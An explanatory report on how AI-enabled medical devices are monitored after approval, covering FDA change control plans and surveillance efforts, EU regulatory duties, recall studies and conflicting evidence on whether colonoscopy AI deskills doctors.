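A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally needs new permission from the FDA. Under a law passed in December 2022, the agency can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and the risks. For example, the maker of a retinal image reader could get advance permission to retrain it for a new camera, if sensitivity on a fixed set of images stays above an agreed level. The maker could not use the plan to have the reader detect a different disease.

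These plans cover only changes that the manufacturer makes, so they do not apply if the hospital's patients change while the model stays the same. In draft guidance from January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA warned that performance "may change or degrade over time" and said manufacturers should generally have a monitoring plan.

Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, but this system is better suited to obvious failures, such as a broken pump, than to a model that slowly becomes less accurate. A doctor who misses a case of sepsis can't tell that the software would have caught a similar case a year earlier. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices. They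 judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, and another 148 contained too little information to tell.

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that manufacturers mostly test AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which don't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked which measures people use after launch, where the data come from, what triggers a closer look, and how users' habits affect performance. The document proposed no policy, and the comment period ended on 1 December 2025.

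Most of what followed was more consultation. On 18 August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices that covers monitoring after launch. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper ranks risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

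A surveillance system is also starting to develop. ECRI (2026) extended its problem-reporting network to AI errors in August, and on 3 December it announced an FDA contract to monitor AI devices in real use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that a group of hospitals will supply 12 months of post-deployment data for public dashboards. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so the dashboards are probably more than a year away. The contract concerns medical devices, so it may not cover decision support that is exempt from FDA review.

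### European duties

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to have a plan for collecting and analysing experience with its product after sale. Manufacturers of most decision support software must also write periodic safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa devices and at least every year for higher classes. All manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died. These rules cover medical devices in general, so they don't specify how to detect a decline in a model's performance.

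The AI Act is more specific. Providers of high-risk systems must collect performance data throughout the system's life. Hospitals must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it has become dangerous, they must suspend it and tell the provider. If a system keeps learning in use, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, which is the feedback problem described above. Like the American plans, the Act lets a provider specify changes in advance so that they don't require a new assessment. But these duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, do not yet apply to medical devices and may never apply to them directly.

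### Which devices do manufacturers recall?

A recall is the formal correction or removal of a faulty device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these recalls, and delayed or lost functions caused 44.

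Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, either on past patients' data or in a prospective trial. Lee and colleagues don't give the exact number, but devices without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each and the others about two, which implies that roughly 45 of the 60 had none. Unvalidated devices accounted for 96.9% of recalls at smaller public companies, 77.7% at established public companies and 40% at private ones.

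Devices without validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. This doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, since careful companies may both test more and build better products. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, perhaps because more hospitals use their products and notice the faults. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US health department said it could not confirm the study's numbers.

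Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found more recalls among devices with missing information about clinical studies. Many of the 903 FDA-authorised devices they studied must also be in the first study, so the two findings are only partly independent.

Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. This suggests that the faults were present from the start, although many devices had been cleared too recently to have had a late recall. Recalls may rarely catch gradual decline. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, and a device that nobody monitors can get worse for years without being recalled.

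### Do clinicians lose their skill?

Clinicians may change after a system goes live, even if the software stays the same. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel in late 2021. After that, the software was on for some days and off for others. The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it.

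| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, and doctors who find more of them prevent more cancers. Detection without the software fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the software become less focused without it.

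But a busier schedule could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani argues that the workload may have tired the doctors, and doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The last row of the table supports him, since detection with AI was also below the old unaided rate, though not significantly. This would be expected if all examinations had become less thorough or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Loss of skill could produce the same pattern if it also affected examinations with AI.

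A longer Japanese study found no decline in unaided detection. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with the software in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, unaided detection held steady for doctors who started with low rates and improved for those who started with high ones. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this the first robust evidence that the software doesn't erode skill, but notes that the research team included developers of the software. The patients examined with and without the software may also have differed. According to *Reply to Henry and East*, doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without the software and 0.7% with it, a gap the researchers attribute to chance or unmeasured differences.

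Loss of skill is a plausible risk that nobody has firmly established. Budzyń and two co-authors later described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials. A trial could randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then test everyone without it.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation", because doctors may turn their attention to tasks the software can't do. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with the software off. Measuring both is sensible, but the practice may not be enough. The Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, and their unaided detection still fell.

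Hospitals should measure doctors' unaided performance before they install a system, because they can't recover that baseline later and will need it if they ever have to switch the system off. If the Polish result is real, a centre that turned off faulty software would find adenomas in 22 of every 100 patients, rather than the 28 it found before installing the software, at least until its doctors regained their old habits.
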